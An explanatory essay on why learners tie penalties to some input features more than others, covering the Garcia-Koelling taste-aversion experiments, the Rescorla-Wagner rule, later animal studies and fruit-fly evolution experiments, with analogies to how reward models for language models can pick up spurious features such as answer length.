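# Which input features learners associate with penalties

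## What it means for a feature to be easier to tie to a penalty

Animals, people and neural networks all learn from negative feedback, and all of them associate it with some features of a situation more readily than others. For example, if a rat drinks sweet water while a light flashes and later falls ill, the taste and the light are equally good signs of the illness. But when tested with each separately, the rat avoids the taste far more than the light. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) traces this finding to *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966), in which rats that received a foot shock instead of falling ill avoided the light more than the taste.

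Engineers who train language models face a similar problem. Suppose raters reject a chatbot's insulting answers, which also happen to be long. The developer wants the model to stop insulting people, but the model may instead learn to give short answers, since that would also have avoided every rejection. Here the insult is the intended feature, the one the developer wants to penalize, and length is a spurious feature, one that accompanies the intended feature in training but that nobody wants to penalize.

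A feature is a property of the input that a learner can detect and use, such as a taste, a colour, a word or the length of a text. Psychologists who study conditioning usually say "cue", which means the same thing here. A penalty is negative feedback in training. For an animal, it is an aversive event, and for a model, it is a negative reward or a label that marks an output as the worse of two. A learner has formed an association when the outcome it predicts, or its behaviour, has come to depend on a feature.

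An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalization over another that fits the training data equally well. The rat's experience fits "sweet water is followed by illness", "flashing lights are followed by illness", and "only the two together are dangerous" equally well. If nearly all rats settle on the first, the preference must have come from the rats themselves.

### Four ways to end up with the same association

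A rat might avoid sweet water after an illness for different reasons, and someone who wants to change what a learner avoids has to know which reason applies.

The taste might predict illness better than the light does. If the light had also flashed on many days when the rat stayed well, the rat would have had good reason to discount it. Predictivity, meaning how reliably a feature indicates the feedback in the training data, is a property of the data and involves no bias. Experimenters remove differences in predictivity by always presenting the two features together.

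Even when features are equally predictive, the taste could still be more available. Availability is how easily a learner can extract and use a feature, whatever the feature predicts. Rats may notice a strong flavour more readily than a brief flash, for example. A difference in availability should show up with any outcome, so if availability alone explained the result, rats that received a shock would also associate it with the taste.

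Selective association is a bias that depends on the pairing of feature and penalty. Rats, for example, more readily associate taste with illness, and lights and noises with shock. The evidence for this bias is strong in rats, but it is much less clear whether neural networks have it. Experiments in which a network learns one feature more easily than another often show only that the feature is more available, not that it is easier to tie to a particular penalty.

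Finally, the rat may have avoided the taste already. Rats are wary of unfamiliar flavours, and Domjan found that making rats ill increased this wariness until they recovered. A rat that avoids a new flavour for these reasons has not learned that the flavour leads to illness, though it may behave the same on a single test as a rat that has. Similarly, a chatbot that wrote short answers before training has not learned brevity from the penalty. In both cases, the solution is to measure the behaviour before training, or in a comparable learner that was not exposed to the pairing.

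More than one of these can hold at once, and a simple model of learning helps to keep them apart.

### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed their rule in 1972 for experiments in which an animal meets one or more cues and then an outcome. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, call it the most influential theory of associative learning. It has also travelled: Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, count human category learning, social psychology and colour aftereffects among the areas in which researchers have applied it. After each trial, the strength V of every cue present changes by

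ΔV_i = α_i × β × (λ − ΣV)

V_i is the associative strength of cue i, which one can read as the part of the expected outcome that the learner attributes to that cue. The learning rate α_i lies between 0 and 1, depends on how salient the cue is, and represents availability in this rule. A second learning rate, β, depends on the outcome. λ is the level at which learning stops, set by the size of the outcome, and ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present. The term in brackets is therefore a prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the learner expected from the cues together.

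A penalty can be represented as a negative λ, which treats punishment as negative reward. The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* uses this treatment as a working convention but describes it as an oversimplification.

Now suppose two cues always appear together before a penalty. The strong cue has α = 0.5 and the weak one α = 0.1; β is 1, λ is −1 and both strengths start at zero. On the first trial the error is −1, so the strong cue's strength changes by 0.5 × −1 = −0.5 and the weak one's by −0.1. Their combined prediction is now −0.6, so the error on the second trial is −0.4 and the strengths change by −0.2 and −0.04.

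| After trial | Strong cue | Weak cue | Sum | Error still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.60 | −0.40 |
| 2 | −0.70 | −0.14 | −0.84 | −0.16 |
| 3 | −0.78 | −0.16 | −0.94 | −0.06 |
| In the limit | −0.83 | −0.17 | −1 | 0 |

The cues split the penalty in proportion to their learning rates, five to one, and the split is permanent because no error is left to learn from once their summed strength reaches −1. Trained alone, the weak cue would have reached −0.9 after 22 trials and continued towards −1. Cue competition stops it at −0.17, an effect psychologists call overshadowing. Earlier theories had no such competition because they compared the outcome with each cue's own strength. Pearce and Bouton regard the use of the sum as by far the most important feature of the rule.

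A weak cue can become more strongly associated with a penalty than a strong cue if it is trained first. If the weak cue appears alone for its 22 trials before the strong one is added, only about −0.1 of the penalty remains unpredicted. The strong cue acquires five sixths of that remainder and ends near −0.08. Leon Kamin found the corresponding effect, called blocking, in rats in the 1960s. Rats that had learned to expect a shock after one stimulus learned very little about a second stimulus added later.

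A more predictive cue also prevails under the rule, but slowly. Suppose the strong cue appears on every trial, the weak cue appears on every other trial, and the penalty comes only when the weak cue is present. The weak cue then predicts the penalty perfectly, and in the long run it takes the whole −1 while the strong cue falls back to zero. But with the same learning rates as before, and with both cues present on the first trial, the strong cue still holds the larger share after the thirteenth trial (−0.44 against −0.40) and falls behind for good only on the fourteenth. A learner whose training ends early can therefore associate the penalty more strongly with the more available feature, even when the other feature predicts it better.

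The rule is far from a complete account of animal learning. Repeated exposure to a cue on its own slows later learning about it, even though the exposure produced no prediction error to learn from. And when animals learn about two cues together and then see only one of them followed by the outcome, their response to the absent cue weakens, but the rule changes the strength only of cues that are present. Later theories address these failures in various ways, for instance by letting α rise and fall with experience. The simple version is still a good place to start when working out why a learner associated a penalty with one feature and not another.

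### Why a reversal needs something more

Navarro's *RW1972*, an online explanation of the model, gives each cue its own α and each outcome its own β. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* also describes separate salience terms for cues and outcomes.

When two cues appear together, the change in each cue's strength is its α multiplied by the same factor, β × (λ − ΣV). If both start from zero, the ratio of their strengths is therefore α₁ to α₂ after every trial, or five to one in the example. Replacing illness with shock changes β and λ, which are the same for both cues. The learner may learn faster or slower, and expect something worse or milder, but the cue with the higher α remains stronger. This is also true when the cues are trained in separate groups of animals with the same outcome, because the strength of a cue trained alone reaches λ × (1 − (1 − α_i × β)ⁿ) after n trials,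 which is greater for a higher α.

The gap between the cues can still shrink. Halving λ halves the gap, and with long enough training in separate groups, both cues approach λ and the gap almost disappears. An experiment in which taste beats light by a wide margin with illness and a narrow margin with shock is therefore weak evidence of a selective association, since a milder shock would produce the same pattern. A reversal is much harder to explain without one because, as Domjan points out, neither a more salient taste nor a stronger illness would predict that the order of the cues switches when the outcome does.

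The argument assumes that the learner starts out indifferent to both cues, and it can fail when this isn't true, which is the fourth reason given above. Suppose the rat is neutral toward the light but already avoids the taste at −0.3, and that the light has the higher α, 0.5 against 0.1. After two trials with a strong outcome (β = 1), the light stands at −0.49 and the taste at −0.40. After two trials with a weak one (β = 0.1), the light stands at −0.07 and the taste at −0.31. The rat therefore avoids the light more in the first case and the taste more in the second, even though neither cue is inherently easier to tie to one outcome than to the other. The baseline matters because subtracting the starting values restores the same five-to-one ratio in both cases.

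A true reversal requires replacing the single α with a separate value for each pair of cue and outcome. If taste has 0.5 and light 0.1 for illness, and the values are swapped for shock, then taste ends at −0.83 after illness and −0.17 after shock, while light ends at −0.17 after illness and −0.83 after shock. These values describe the bias but don't explain it, and where they might come from is a separate question.

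Not everyone thinks the rule needs repair. *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* (2022), a paper on how people adjust their reaching movements, credits the rule with capturing how a cue's relevance constrains learning, and gives taste and nausea as its example. One can assign taste a high α in a nausea experiment. But also assigning it a low α in a shock experiment makes α depend on the outcome, which adds the pairing parameter without giving it a symbol, so the disagreement seems to be about notation.

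### How a network receives penalties

In reinforcement learning, a model acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its weights to earn more. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the goal as maximizing the average reward, or a sum that discounts later rewards. A penalty is a negative reward or, in many algorithms, any reward below the expected one. Some methods train the network to predict future reward from the features of its situation, while others directly lower the probability of the action that did badly. The predictive methods closely parallel the rat's learning. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* derives the Rescorla-Wagner rule as gradient descent on the squared prediction error, the same general procedure that trains neural networks. It also shows that a standard reinforcement learning method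 with a linear predictor reduces exactly to this rule when only immediate reward counts. That version has a single learning rate for all cues, but α still differs in effect between features that the input represents with different strengths, because the change in a feature's contribution grows with the square of the feature's size.

For most of what people want from a language model, no formula gives the reward. Developers therefore often train a second network, the reward model, on human or AI judgements, and let it score the outputs of the first. Leike and colleagues present this as a way to separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. The judgements frequently come as pairs: a rater sees two answers to one request and marks the better. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the usual training objective treats the probability that the rater prefers answer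 A to answer B as

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training a reward model raises the probability P that it assigns to the choice the rater made. This pushes up the score of the preferred answer and penalizes the dispreferred answer by pushing its score down. A feature of the dispreferred answer loses credit only to the extent that the preferred answer lacks it. In a reward model that adds up weighted features, each weight changes in proportion to (1 − P) times the difference between the two answers on that feature. If both answers are equally long, the weight on length doesn't change.

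Cue competition also carries over. Suppose every rejected answer is both insulting and long, and every preferred answer is neither. At the start P is 0.5, and both weights get an update of 0.5 times the learning rate. If length is the easier feature and its weight soon reaches −3, P is already about 0.95, and updates to the insult weight are about a tenth of their original size. Unlike in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the updates never quite reach zero, but they may be too small to matter by the time training stops.

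The finished reward model then supplies the rewards for reinforcement learning, so if it has learned to penalize length, it will penalize the chatbot for length. (Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and apply much the same objective to the chatbot itself.) Leike and colleagues' hopes for the approach depend on having the right data and a reward model that generalizes correctly from them. An inductive bias can prevent the reward model from generalizing correctly.

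For a rat, illness and shock differ in kind as well as in strength. In the simplest set-up, a network's reward is a single number, so a penalty of −1 for an insult is identical to a penalty of −1 for a wrong date. A bias specific to one kind of penalty would therefore have to come from the inputs that accompany it or from the effects of earlier training on the weights.

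## How the rat experiments showed a bias specific to the kind of penalty

The experiment with sweet water and flashing lights grew out of research on radiation. In the early 1950s, John Garcia exposed rats to low doses at a US Navy laboratory in San Francisco and found very little effect, except that they drank less in the radiation chamber. Their water came in plastic bottles there and in glass ones in their home cages. Garcia suspected that the plastic gave the water a taste, and when he added saccharin to the water in the chamber, the rats came to avoid the sweetened water. The compartment where the rats were irradiated had accompanied the illness just as the taste had, but according to American Scientist's *Taste, Sickness, and Learning* (2015), Garcia noticed that they seldom avoided it. When they did, the avoidance took longer to establish and was less stable.

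Garcia and Koelling added a second penalty to test whether rats simply learn faster about tastes than about places. Rats licked a spout that delivered mildly sweetened water, and licking also set off a flashing light and a clicker. Some rats then fell ill from radiation or a lithium injection, and others received a shock to the feet. After several of these trials, the experimenters tested the sweet taste separately from the light and clicks. The rats that had been ill avoided the sweet water but kept licking when the spout flashed and clicked, while the shocked rats avoided the flashing, clicking spout but kept drinking the sweet water.

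Most learning theorists of the time would have predicted a different result, because they assumed that an animal could learn to associate any stimulus it perceives with any outcome equally easily. *From fringe to mainstream*, Gradowski's history of how psychologists received Garcia's work, quotes Pavlov's claim that "any natural phenomenon chosen at will" can become a conditioned stimulus.

The rats produced both cues themselves by licking, which Domjan counts as a strength of the experiment. If the light had come on by itself while the rats had to drink to get the taste, that difference might have explained the result. A repeat published by Garcia and others in 1968 was weaker on this point. As Garcia (1981) recalled, the cues were the size and taste of food pellets. Shock made the rats avoid pellets of a certain size and illness made them avoid a certain taste, but a rat can see a pellet's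 size without having to eat it, as it must to taste it. This flaw probably did not affect the result, because Domjan and N. E. Wilson found the same bias in 1972 with rats that received both kinds of cue passively.

### What the crossed design rules out

A crossed design pairs each of two features with each of two kinds of feedback. Only this design can show a reversal, in which rats learn more about one feature with one kind of feedback and more about the other feature with the other kind. Neither a more salient taste nor a stronger illness would produce a reversal.

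The interaction contrast puts a number on the result. It is the advantage of one feature over the other under one kind of feedback, minus the same advantage under the other kind:

contrast = (taste − light, after illness) − (taste − light, after shock)

Each term measures aversion, for example as the percentage by which a rat cuts its drinking. Two hypothetical sets of results show what the contrast can and cannot establish.

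| Invented case | Taste, illness | Light, illness | Taste, shock | Light, shock | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The order of the cues reverses | 90 | 20 | 30 | 80 | 70 − (−50) = 120 |
| Shock is a third as effective as illness | 90 | 60 | 30 | 20 | 30 − 10 = 20 |

The contrast cancels any effect that adds the same amount to a cue's score under both penalties, or the same amount to both cues' scores under one penalty. But the contrast is also positive in the second case, where the only cause is a weaker shock. In that case the taste produces 1.5 times the aversion of the light under either penalty, so the contrast is zero on a logarithmic scale. The reversal in the first case remains under any change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order. The contrast is therefore useful for measuring the size of a bias, but the evidence that the bias is selective comes mainly from the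 reversal.

Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, when two cues appear together, each cue's strength changes over training by its own α times a total, S, that both cues share. Replacing illness with shock changes S, which moves both strengths in the same direction. The rule therefore predicts that if illness leaves rats with more aversion to the taste than shock does, it also leaves them with more aversion to the light. In Garcia and Koelling's experiment, illness produced more aversion to the taste than shock did, but less to the light. The rule makes this prediction even if rats dislike one of the cues from the start, as long as both groups start out alike.

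Domjan points out that the experiment's design is symmetrical, so it is as much a discovery about lights, noises and shock as about taste and illness, though people often describe it in terms of the latter pair. He also notes that other researchers, under very different conditions, have taught rats to avoid a taste by pairing it with shock. The bias makes some associations harder to learn, but not impossible.

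### The missing control groups

All the rats in the 1966 experiment received a cue and a penalty together, so the results could not show how much they would have drunk without conditioning or whether their aversions depended on the pairing. An animal that has recently suffered something unpleasant may avoid a cue that never accompanied it, an effect psychologists call pseudoconditioning.

Garcia remembered some reviewers complaining that the 1966 experiment used too many treatments and others complaining that it used too few. Gradowski presents the rejections as gatekeeping by an orthodoxy under threat, and some of the reviews she describes were plainly unfair. But one reviewer of a companion paper, on illness that follows a taste after a delay, objected to the lack of controls for pseudoconditioning. M. E. Bitterman, a prominent learning theorist, made the same complaint about taste-aversion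 research in *Science* in 1975. The objection was a good one, whatever either critic thought of Garcia's conclusions.

Domjan and Wilson had already answered part of Bitterman's objection in 1972. They repeated the crossed design and added rats that received a harmless salt-water injection after the cue. These rats showed how animals respond to the taste and the audiovisual cue when nothing bad has followed either one, and the bias remained. However, a salt-water control can't settle whether the pairing matters, because its rats have never experienced illness or shock. Domjan writes that he thought Bitterman misguided at the time and saw the problem only when he read a 1976 review by Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland.

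### Whether the penalty changes what the rat notices

Rescorla and Holland suggested that shock might make a rat more sensitive to sights and sounds, and that illness might make it more sensitive to tastes. This could produce the 1966 result in two ways. First, over several training trials, the shock on one trial may draw the rat's attention to the light on the next, so that it learns about the light faster. In the Rescorla-Wagner rule, this would mean that earlier shocks raised the light's α. Second, the rat may learn nothing about what the light predicts, and avoid it in the test only because shocks have made it more easily startled by lights in general.

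Domjan and his doctoral student Van Miller tested whether such sensitization exists and published the results in 1981. In their first experiment, rats got used to a drinking spout that set off either a noise or a light. The rats then received a shock and chose between two spouts, one for each cue. They avoided whichever cue was new to them, although neither cue had ever accompanied a shock. This happened only when the shock came immediately before the test, and a five-minute gap eliminated the effect.

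The second experiment did the same for illness. Rats given lithium 35 minutes earlier drank less of an unfamiliar saccharin solution, relative to familiar water, but rats given it six hours earlier did not. The third experiment tested each penalty with each kind of cue. Shock made rats warier only of lights and noises, and illness made them warier only of the taste.

Rescorla and Holland were right that the effect exists. Miller and Domjan produced the same reversal as Garcia and Koelling in rats that could not have learned that either cue led to a penalty. A reversal in a crossed design is therefore not enough to prove a selective association. The experimenter also has to show that the reversal depends on which cue came before which penalty.

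### One trial, and both penalties for every conditioned rat

The sensitization was short-lived, which suggested excluding it by training each rat in a single trial, so that no earlier penalty could affect what the rat attended to when it met the cue. Until 1981, the only three published papers to report the full effect had used several conditioning trials, but Miller and Domjan then obtained it with one.

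That left the test itself, since a rat shocked during training might still be more sensitive to lights when it next met one. Rescorla and Holland had proposed a remedy for this as well, which was to give every animal both penalties and vary only which of them followed the cue. Miller and Domjan used six groups in the experiment that did so:

| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 | Days 3 to 5 | Day 6 | Result |
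|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light, then lithium | Shock | Chamber alone | Light test | No evidence of learning |
| 2 | Light, then shock | Lithium | Chamber alone | Light test | Almost complete suppression |
| 3 | Light, then salt water | Salt water | Chamber alone | Light test | Baseline |
| 4 | Saccharin, then lithium | Shock | Chamber alone | Saccharin test | Almost complete suppression |
| 5 | Saccharin, then shock | Lithium | Chamber alone | Saccharin test | No evidence of learning |
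| 6 | Saccharin, then salt water | Salt water | Chamber alone | Saccharin test | Baseline |

On the first day, each rat licked a spout that produced either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin. The three days of exposure to the chamber alone served to remove any fear of the place that might have reduced drinking in the test. On the last day, each rat could drink from a spout that produced its cue or from one that gave plain water.

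By then, the rats in groups 1 and 2 had each seen the light once, been ill once and received shock once. If shock made rats wary of lights, both groups should have avoided the light, but only group 2, which saw the light just before the shock, did so. The same reasoning applies to the taste in groups 4 and 5. Group 1 also received its shock a day later than group 2, so any lingering wariness of lights from the shock should have been greater in group 1, which showed none.

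Three experiments in this paper and two more by Miller in 1984 equalized exposure to the penalties in this way. Domjan thinks they settle the matter, and complains that Rescorla, in a 1988 review, cited this work as sound but still offered differential sensitization as a possible explanation. Domjan has the stronger case, because the test came four days after the last penalty and the sensitization he and Miller had measured was undetectable after six hours.

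### Learning or drinking

All of these experiments measured how much a rat drank or how fast it licked. The rats in group 5 may have learned that the taste led to shock without this affecting their drinking. Rats may have one set of responses to danger and another to bad food, and a test of drinking might pick up only some of them.

In 1984 Miller tested for the bias in other ways. In his first experiment he removed the spout and recorded how long the rats stayed near where it had been. Rats with a history of illness avoided the place if the spout had given them the taste, but not if it had produced the light. Rats with a history of shock avoided it after the light but not after the taste. The comparison is fair because a rat could avoid a place in response to either cue and either penalty.

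In his second experiment, Miller replaced the spouts with a tube that delivered saccharin straight into the mouth, and used bursts of white noise as the other cue. After conditioning with shock, the noise made rats freeze, and they reared up less often. After conditioning with illness, the taste made them gape, wipe their chins and shake their heads. Neither set of responses appeared in the rats that had received the other penalty. This shows that the bias extends beyond drinking. It is weaker evidence about learning than the first experiment, though, because rats gape when something tastes sickening. A rat that had learned to expect a shock after the taste might not gape.

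Domjan concludes that the selectivity lies in the association itself, which is the most natural reading of the two experiments together. But animals sometimes fail to show an association in a test and then show it after a reminder, such as another encounter with the penalty. A rat that ignores the light after illness may therefore have learned less about it, or may have learned something it doesn't readily retrieve. The difference usually doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what a penalty will make the animal avoid.

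There is less evidence for this effect than its fame suggests. By Domjan's count, researchers had published about three thousand reports of conditioned taste aversion by the time he wrote, but fewer than a dozen papers on the bright-noisy-water effect. Garcia's group had published two with the complete crossed design and Domjan's group five, including studies of newborn rats. Most other studies test only one combination of cue and penalty, such as taste with illness, so they can't reveal a selective association, however strong the aversion they find. Domjan's explanation for the shortage is that only someone who doubted that all learning follows the same laws would use both shock and poison in one experiment, since a biologist interested in feeding has no reason to study shock and one interested in defence against predators has no reason to study poison.

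### Light and tone, food and shock

Bitterman was still unpersuaded in 2006, when he wrote that taste-aversion studies lacked any meaningful control over the cue, the penalty or the interval between them. Domjan replies that Bitterman's own experiments on free-flying honeybees were just as loosely controlled. Even if that is true, the kind of penalty is hard to separate from its timing in the taste-aversion experiments, because illness builds up slowly and a shock is over at once. Studies that use a light and a tone as the cues, and food and shock as the outcomes, largely avoid this problem. They also compare a reward with a penalty, whereas Garcia and Koelling compared two penalties.

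*Hedonics and the "Selective Associations" Biological Constraint on Learning* (Weiss and Panlilio, 2015) describes the first of these experiments, which Foree and LoLordo published in 1973. Hungry pigeons learned to press a foot treadle whenever a tone and a red light came on together for five seconds. Pressing produced grain for one group and prevented a shock for the other. Foree and LoLordo then presented the tone and the light separately. The pigeons that had worked for grain pressed a lot during the light and very little during the tone, while those that had worked to avoid shock pressed more during the tone. Since both groups made the same response, a difference between feeding and defensive behaviour can't easily explain the reversal.

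Shapiro, Jacobs and LoLordo (1980), in *Stimulus-reinforcer interactions in Pavlovian conditioning of pigeons*, obtained the same result when the food or shock arrived regardless of what the bird did. After training with food, the red light made pigeons peck. After training with shock, the tone made them raise their heads and prance. The same pattern appeared when the experimenters spaced the trials widely, which makes it less likely that each outcome was affecting attention on the next trial. In other groups, each cue appeared alone with its outcome, so the weaker cue had no competitor, but the tone was still not an effective signal for food, nor the light for shock. Control birds, for which the cues predicted nothing, showed no difference in their responses to the two cues.

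Rats behave similarly. In 1982, Schindler and Weiss trained them to press a lever for food or to postpone shock while a tone and a light were on. The light controlled more of the pressing for food, and the tone controlled more of the pressing to avoid shock. In one experiment, every rat received both food and shock in the same session, but only one of the two was linked to the cues. Miller and Domjan had used the same remedy, and the bias persisted here too.

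The tone and light marked the good part of the session for the pigeons and rats that worked for food, but the bad part for those that worked to avoid shock, because no shocks came when the cues were off. The bias might therefore depend on whether the cues signal something better or worse than the alternative, rather than on food or shock as such.

Weiss, Panlilio and Schindler (1993) tested this idea without shock in *Selective associations produced solely with appetitive contingencies*. One group of rats earned all its food by pressing a lever while a tone and light were on. The other group pressed the lever to end the tone and light, and received all its food when they were off, for not pressing. The two groups pressed at nearly the same rate during the cues (13.9 and 12.9 presses a minute) and spent about half of each session with them. When the tone and light were presented separately,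 the first group made 65.0% of its presses during the light, and the second group made 39.6%. Among the ten rats, every rat in the first group made a larger share of its presses during the light than any rat in the second.

The light's advantage over the tone was 30.0 percentage points in the first group and −20.8 in the second, a difference of 50.8 points. If each cue has a single α and rats press in proportion to a cue's strength, the Rescorla-Wagner rule would predict the same share for the light in both groups.

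A second experiment from the same year used only shock. While the tone and light were on, each press postponed shock by 25 seconds for both groups, and both received about 0.4 shocks a minute. When the cues were off, one group received no shocks, while the other received unpredictable, unavoidable shocks and was also shocked for pressing. In the separate tests, the rats that had been safe without the cues made almost 80% of their presses during the tone. The other rats, for which the cues had brought relative relief, pressed almost entirely during the light, even though they had been shocked while it was on. Panlilio and Weiss repeated both experiments with pigeons in 2005. The pattern held, although in the food-only version the shift towards the tone was smaller and the pigeons never responded more to the tone than to the light.

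Weiss and Panlilio conclude that, for lights and tones, relative value determines which cue controls the rats' behavior. They also report that prior training overrode this bias. When rats first learned about the disadvantaged cue on its own, it kept control after the experimenters added the other cue, consistent with Kamin's blocking effect.

Relative value can't explain the results with taste and illness, because rats associate illness and shock with different cues even though both are worse than no penalty. The animal evidence therefore shows two kinds of bias, one that depends on whether an outcome is better or worse than the alternative and one that depends on which bad outcome occurs. A network whose only feedback is a single number could in principle have the first, because the number can be higher or lower than expected.

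## Where the biases of animals and people come from

Natural selection may have favoured rats that readily associated tastes with illness. Or each rat may acquire the bias from its own experience, or learn quickly about tastes because food matters to it. A bias that comes from earlier experience (which for a network includes pretraining) should change if that experience changes, while an inherited bias will reappear in every new animal. But prior training can outweigh a bias, as it did in Weiss and Panlilio's rats, so even an inherited bias need not determine what an animal learns.

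### Evolution, experience and relevance

Martin Seligman argued in the early 1970s that evolution has prepared animals to learn some associations easily and others only with difficulty. He placed associations on a scale from prepared to contraprepared, and used the idea to explain why people often develop phobias of snakes and spiders but seldom of cars or electric outlets, which endanger most people more today. Arne Öhman and Susan Mineka later developed this into the theory of a "fear module", an evolved system for learning to fear ancestral threats. Dang, Xiao and Mao (2015), in *A new account of the conditioning bias to out-groups*, give three signs of prepared learning: it can happen in a single trial, it resists extinction (the fading of a response after the penalty stops), and it is insensitive to cognitive manipulations, such as telling people that no more shocks are coming.

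In the second account, the biases come from the learner's past experience. Learners are slow to associate a familiar cue with an outcome if the cue has never signalled anything before, an effect called latent inhibition. People also learn faster about cues that have been good predictors in the past, which is called learned predictiveness.

*Effects of Outcome Predictability on Human Learning* (Griffiths and Thorwart, 2017) describes a similar effect for outcomes. In one experiment, people had to work out which foods a fictional Mr. X was allergic to. At first he ate only vegetables, which predicted his stomach reactions but not his skin reactions. Then he ate only fruit, which predicted both. People learned which fruits upset his stomach faster than they learned which ones irritated his skin. Experience within a single experiment was therefore enough to make one kind of bad outcome easier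 to learn about than another.

None of these effects can explain a reversal by itself. Latent inhibition and learned predictiveness would change a cue's α whatever the outcome, and Griffiths and Thorwart's simulations show that a history of unpredictability could work by lowering β or λ, which are the same for every cue. To produce Garcia and Koelling's result, the rat would have to learn from experience about particular pairs of cues and outcomes, for example that lights have nothing to do with stomach aches. In 1973, Nicholas Mackintosh studied a similar effect called learned irrelevance, in which animals learn to ignore a cue that predicts no change in the outcome. Griffiths and Thorwart point out that many such findings have a simpler explanation. The animal may have come to expect the outcome from its surroundings, which then block learning about the cue.

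Testa proposed in 1974 that animals more readily associate events that are similar in location and in how they unfold over time. A taste lingers and illness comes on slowly, whereas clicks and shocks both start and stop abruptly. A general preference for similar events could therefore produce a reversal without inherited knowledge of food or pain and without much experience.

In *Achievement motivation modulates Pavlovian aversive conditioning to goal-relevant stimuli*, Stussi, Ferrero and colleagues (2019) propose the third account, which is that people and animals learn more readily about anything they detect as relevant to their goals, needs or values. It can be pleasant or unpleasant, and it need not have mattered to their ancestors. Snakes and angry faces are relevant to survival, so this account explains the same findings as preparedness. It also predicts that the bias extends to pleasant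 things and differs between people with different concerns. But relevance here is a property of the cue, so it could explain the rats' behaviour only if the relevance of tastes and lights changed with the penalty.

### Newborn rats and vampire bats

In 1982, Gemberling and Domjan repeated the crossed design with one-day-old rats. Newborn rats can't yet see or hear, so the experimenters replaced the lights and noises with the texture of a surface. Pups that fell ill came to avoid only the taste, and pups that received a shock came to avoid only the texture.

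This is the strongest evidence against the idea that rats acquire the bias through experience, but a one-day-old animal has already had some experience. Versace and Vallortigara (2015), in *Origins of Knowledge*, note that early knowledge can come from before birth. Ducklings prefer the calls of their own species partly because they heard their own calls as embryos. A rat fetus may well encounter tastes, but to acquire this bias it would also have to learn that tastes go with sickness and textures with pain, and it is hard to see how it could learn both in the womb. Testa's proposal is harder to rule out, because the pups' tastes and illnesses had the same time courses as those of adults.

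Vampire bats, by contrast, live on a single food and fail to learn taste aversions (Greggor, Thornton and Clayton, 2016, *Harnessing learning biases is essential for applying social learning in conservation*). The usual explanation is evolutionary. A rat that samples many foods needs to learn which ones make it ill, but an animal that drinks only blood has little use for this ability. However, an adult vampire bat has also never had to choose foods by taste, and the differences between flavours may not matter to it. The result therefore fits all three accounts. Raising bats on a varied diet would test the role of experience.

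We also can't conclude that specialists generally lose the ability. In *Species differences in learning about gustatory and visual stimuli*, Burns and Saltz (2024) compared two closely related fruit flies. *Drosophila sechellia* lives almost exclusively on noni, a toxic fruit, while *Drosophila simulans* lives on many kinds of fruit. Each fly first chose between plain food and imitation noni, or between striped and zigzag surroundings. Burns and Saltz then added quinine, which is bitter, to one of the two options, and tested the fly's preference again without quinine.

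The specialist fly learned to avoid tastes that had accompanied quinine, while the generalist showed no evidence of learning in any treatment. The specialist also learned to approach visual patterns that had accompanied quinine. Neither result is what one would expect from the flies' diets. Burns and Saltz had reared both species on the same food, so the difference between them is probably inherited. The generalist can learn from some penalties, since another study found that it could learn to avoid odours that had accompanied electric shock. That study used both a different cue and a different penalty, so we can't tell which of them explains the different result.

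### Forty generations of fruit flies

In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) controlled evolutionary history, which researchers can only guess at when they compare species. They started with a simple model of when evolution should favour learning one association better than another. The key variable is how reliably a stimulus, an action and its consequence are statistically associated.

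An invented example shows why reliability matters. Suppose a fly has to choose between two places to lay its eggs, one of which is bad. From earlier experience, it has one clue based on odour, which is right 90% of the time, and another based on colour, which is right 50% of the time. If the clues err independently, a fly that learns only about odour chooses well 90% of the time. A fly that learns equally about both, and picks at random when they disagree, does much worse:

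- Both clues are right 45% of the time, and the fly chooses well.
- Both are wrong 5% of the time, and it chooses badly.
- They disagree 50% of the time, and it chooses well in half of these cases.

The second fly is therefore right only 70% of the time. Its ability to learn about colour lowers its accuracy by 20 percentage points, so selection should weaken that ability. If colour were the more reliable clue, selection should weaken learning about odour instead.

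Dunlap and Stephens tested this by controlling how reliably quinine accompanied a particular odour or colour. The flies chose between two egg-laying sites that differed in odour and colour (blog post *“Prepared learning” in bats*, 2016). Dunlap-Lehtilä first reported the experiment in the dissertation *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (2009) and described the design as a full factorial, meaning that the experimenters used every combination of odour reliability and colour reliability. Some populations could therefore rely only on odour, and others only on colour.

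After 40 generations, each fly population learned better about whichever cue, odour or colour, had been reliable for it. Where odour had been reliable and colour unreliable, the flies became more sensitive to pairings of quinine with odour and less sensitive to pairings with colour. A general improvement in learning can't explain both changes, though such improvements can also evolve. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, had earlier selected, over 51 generations, flies that remembered which egg-laying material had contained quinine, to see whether learning would improve.

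This is good evidence that evolution can change which features a learner associates with a penalty. It is weaker evidence that a selective association evolved, because quinine was the only penalty. The flies in the odour populations may have become better at learning about odours whatever the consequence, or may have developed a keener sense of smell. Training the evolved flies with a second penalty, such as shock, would show whether the advantage of odour depends on quinine. Dunlap and Stephens say that the flies evolved "prepared learning", which is reasonable if the term means only that some associations have become easier to learn.

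### When a learner benefits from an inherited bias

In a separate 30-generation experiment in her dissertation, Dunlap tested when learning should evolve at all by varying how reliable experience was and how constant the best action remained. The combination determined whether the flies evolved to learn. If the same site is always bad, a fly can avoid it from birth. Learning is more useful when the bad site changes but experience is still a good guide to it.

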